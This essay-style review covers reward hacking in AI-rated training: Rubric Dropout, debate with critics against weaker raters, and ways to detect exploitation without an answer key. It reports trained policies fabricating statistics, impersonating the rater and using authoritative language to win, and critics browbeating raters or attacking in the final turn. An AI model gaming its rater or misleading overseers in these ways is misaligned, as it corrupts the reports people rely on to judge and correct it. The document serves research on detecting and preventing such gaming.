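Yang and colleagues kept the cheap rater and changed the rubric during training. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each step, always leaving at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. All 16 replies to the same prompt are graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion is no longer guaranteed to earn a reward at every step.

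On the bridge rubric, a rater that misses the invented survey scores the dishonest argument 3 points higher than the honest one on sufficiency, 2 points lower on answering the main objection, and the same on the other three criteria. With the full rubric, the dishonest argument wins every time. If dropout keeps a random three of the five criteria, the dishonest argument wins in six of the ten possible combinations, loses in three, and ties in one. Training still pushes towards the fabrication on average, but much less consistently.

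Yang and colleagues' experiments show a similar slowing. They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the rater. Every 20 steps, a stronger rater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to separate sets of questions. When no criteria were dropped, the score Sonnet gave the largest model in science fell by 21.5 points after its peak. Dropping about 30% of criteria reduced the fall to 18.0 points, and dropping about 50% reduced it to 16.4.

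The better dropout setting raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score over the last 200 of the 600 training steps by 7 points in science and about 2 in medicine, but it hardly changed peak scores. Dropout therefore mainly limits the damage from training for too long, and a developer who knew when to stop would gain little from it.

Dropping criteria independently works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If a rubric asks for clear organisation in three ways and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved the scores further.

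Neither version fixes a bad rubric. If 90% of the weight rewards adding content, a random half of the criteria will usually have the same imbalance. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing remedies and proposes repairing rubrics before training starts, which developers could combine with either version.

### Adding an opponent

A rater that reads only one side has to find the flaws in it unaided. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI argues against the first and the rater sees both arguments. This should help if recognising a flaw that the second AI points out is easier than finding it alone.

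*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested this on questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama defended different answers, one right and one wrong. The rater, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy to persuade the rater with no opponent, arguing for the wrong answer half the time. This is close to the position of an AI that must persuade people of an assigned conclusion.

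Training with an opponent (debate) and training without one both made the models more convincing. Debate training also raised the rater's accuracy by 4 percentage points, even though it rewarded debaters only for winning. Training without an opponent didn't improve accuracy.

After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. The models trained without an opponent quoted 70% fewer, though this trend was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The debaters' success with the original rater and with a different one correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the models without opponents, which had apparently learned what worked on one particular rater.

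Seeing both sides improved the rater's accuracy more than rebuttal did. The rater was right 68% of the time when it read one side's speeches, 75% when it read separate one-sided cases for both answers, and 77% when it read a real debate, where each side could respond to the other. A designer could apply this fairly easily by showing raters the AI's argument for a new bridge next to a good argument for repairs.

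### Training with a critic against a weaker rater

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, tests debate in the harder case where the rater is weaker than the policy. The researchers trained a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a rater that did not learn during training. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

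One copy of the policy, the generator, solves a problem, and another copy, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The rater reads both and decides eight times whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training updates the same model in both roles, but the developer afterwards keeps only the generator's solutions, so the listener of a persuasive AI trained this way would never see the critic.

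Without a critic, the rater's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The generator learned to use authoritative language and insert comments that impersonated the rater. The rater's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the rater remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The highest accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between relying on the rater alone and rewarding correct answers directly.

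The 2-point improvement is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stable accuracy is more useful, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But the researchers also cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Some of the delay in exploitation could come from this slower training.

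Two alternatives failed. One showed the rater two solutions and had it pick the better one, as many argument-quality datasets do, but the policy learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it did single ratings. The other made the generator write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and led to a faster decline.

### Critics that exploit the rater

The critic is also trying to persuade the rater, and has the advantage of replying to a finished solution. In early experiments, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They acknowledge that the limit could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

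Instructions had less influence than the reward. The default prompt told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and often raised trivial objections to the wording of the problem. When told to give wrong answers, the generator also learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

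This is encouraging for mathematics, but an AI assigned a side doesn't have that easier way to win when the evidence favours the other side.

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics exploited the rater in a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems. The critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms. Some agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The rater increasingly rejected correct answers, and this happened faster when it was a small Llama model than when it was as capable as the debaters.

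The generator's accuracy rose anyway, and with the weaker rater it rose more than it did without a critic. This can happen because the reward only needs to favour correct answers on average. If the critic pressures the rater into accepting only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, the generator still does best by giving correct solutions. The published curves come from a single run of each method, and the researchers say they put more effort into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

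Both studies found that critics try to exploit the rater, but their results differ on whether debate makes the rater less reliable overall. Kenton and colleagues think this is partly because the earlier team used problems that its model could mostly solve before training. The word limits may also matter.

Two studies that did not train any models help explain when a critic is useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helps only if it is better than the rater at telling right answers from wrong ones and the rater checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used best-of-n sampling and found that additional rounds of debate made the rater harder to exploit, but optimising the critic as well as the generator made no measurable difference.

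The last result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a fixed critic was no better than none. However, the last result came from an untrained generator, which may not have been able to find new tricks that a fixed critic would miss.

Elasky and colleagues' first condition is the difficult one to meet for contested arguments. A critic with access to the inspection report could easily know more than the rater about the bridge's condition, but it is less obvious that any critic would be better at judging whether the town should spend its money on a new one.

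### Detecting exploitation without an answer key

The researchers in all these experiments could recognise exploitation because they had a better check than the training rater. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers, Wang and colleagues knew which bias they had added, and Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models. There is no answer key for a question such as whether a town should replace its bridge. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions, a rater may also find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that only sound plausible.

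Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model as a substitute for the truth while testing debate on smaller policies and raters. That could show whether a method works in general, but it wouldn't help a company check its most capable model. The stronger model may also share the rater's mistakes. If three panel members each independently notice a fabricated survey 90% of the time, all three will notice it only 73% of the time, and a measure that requires unanimity will miss the other 27%. If none of them can recognise the fabrication, the measured exploitation rate will be zero.

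Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger rater can't explain why its scores fall while the training rater's scores rise. A growing gap between the two is therefore a useful warning sign of exploitation. But the absence of a gap is only weak evidence against exploitation, since both scores would also rise together if the policy had found a trick that worked on both raters.

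Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to detect exploitation without an outside rater. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria during training. In each run, this measure closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak rater, it stopped improving partway through training, even though the reward kept rising.

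However, the measure can't detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong rater, the measure kept improving to the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model because the policy had learned to meet the rubric's flawed criteria.

Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training records. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a feature that is spreading among high-scoring answers, and then narrows down when it began to spread. The agent has no access to the ordinary rater's separate score or the added bonus. In the six runs with exploitation, its best version estimated the starting point to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of those runs.

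The agent was looking for fairly uniform features, such as self-praise. A persuader that invents a different statistic for each listener would leave a less obvious pattern. Someone would have to notice that precise statistics were becoming more common and then check whether they were true.

Many factual claims can be checked, even in an argument about a contested question. An auditor could look up every source in a random sample of highly rated arguments and see whether the share of false claims rises during training. The developer could also mix in questions with known answers and track whether the rater's mistakes on them increase.

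Kenton and colleagues' results give some reason to think that a model that exploits the rater on contested questions would do so on other questions too. When they trained on a fifth of the math problems, the ability to win over the rater carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them did. They suggest this is because a rater's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

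These checks could still miss exploitation by a policy that uses only true facts but has learned to make weak reasons look sufficient. An auditor can confirm that two of the six supports are corroded, but can't look up whether that is a good enough reason to replace the bridge.
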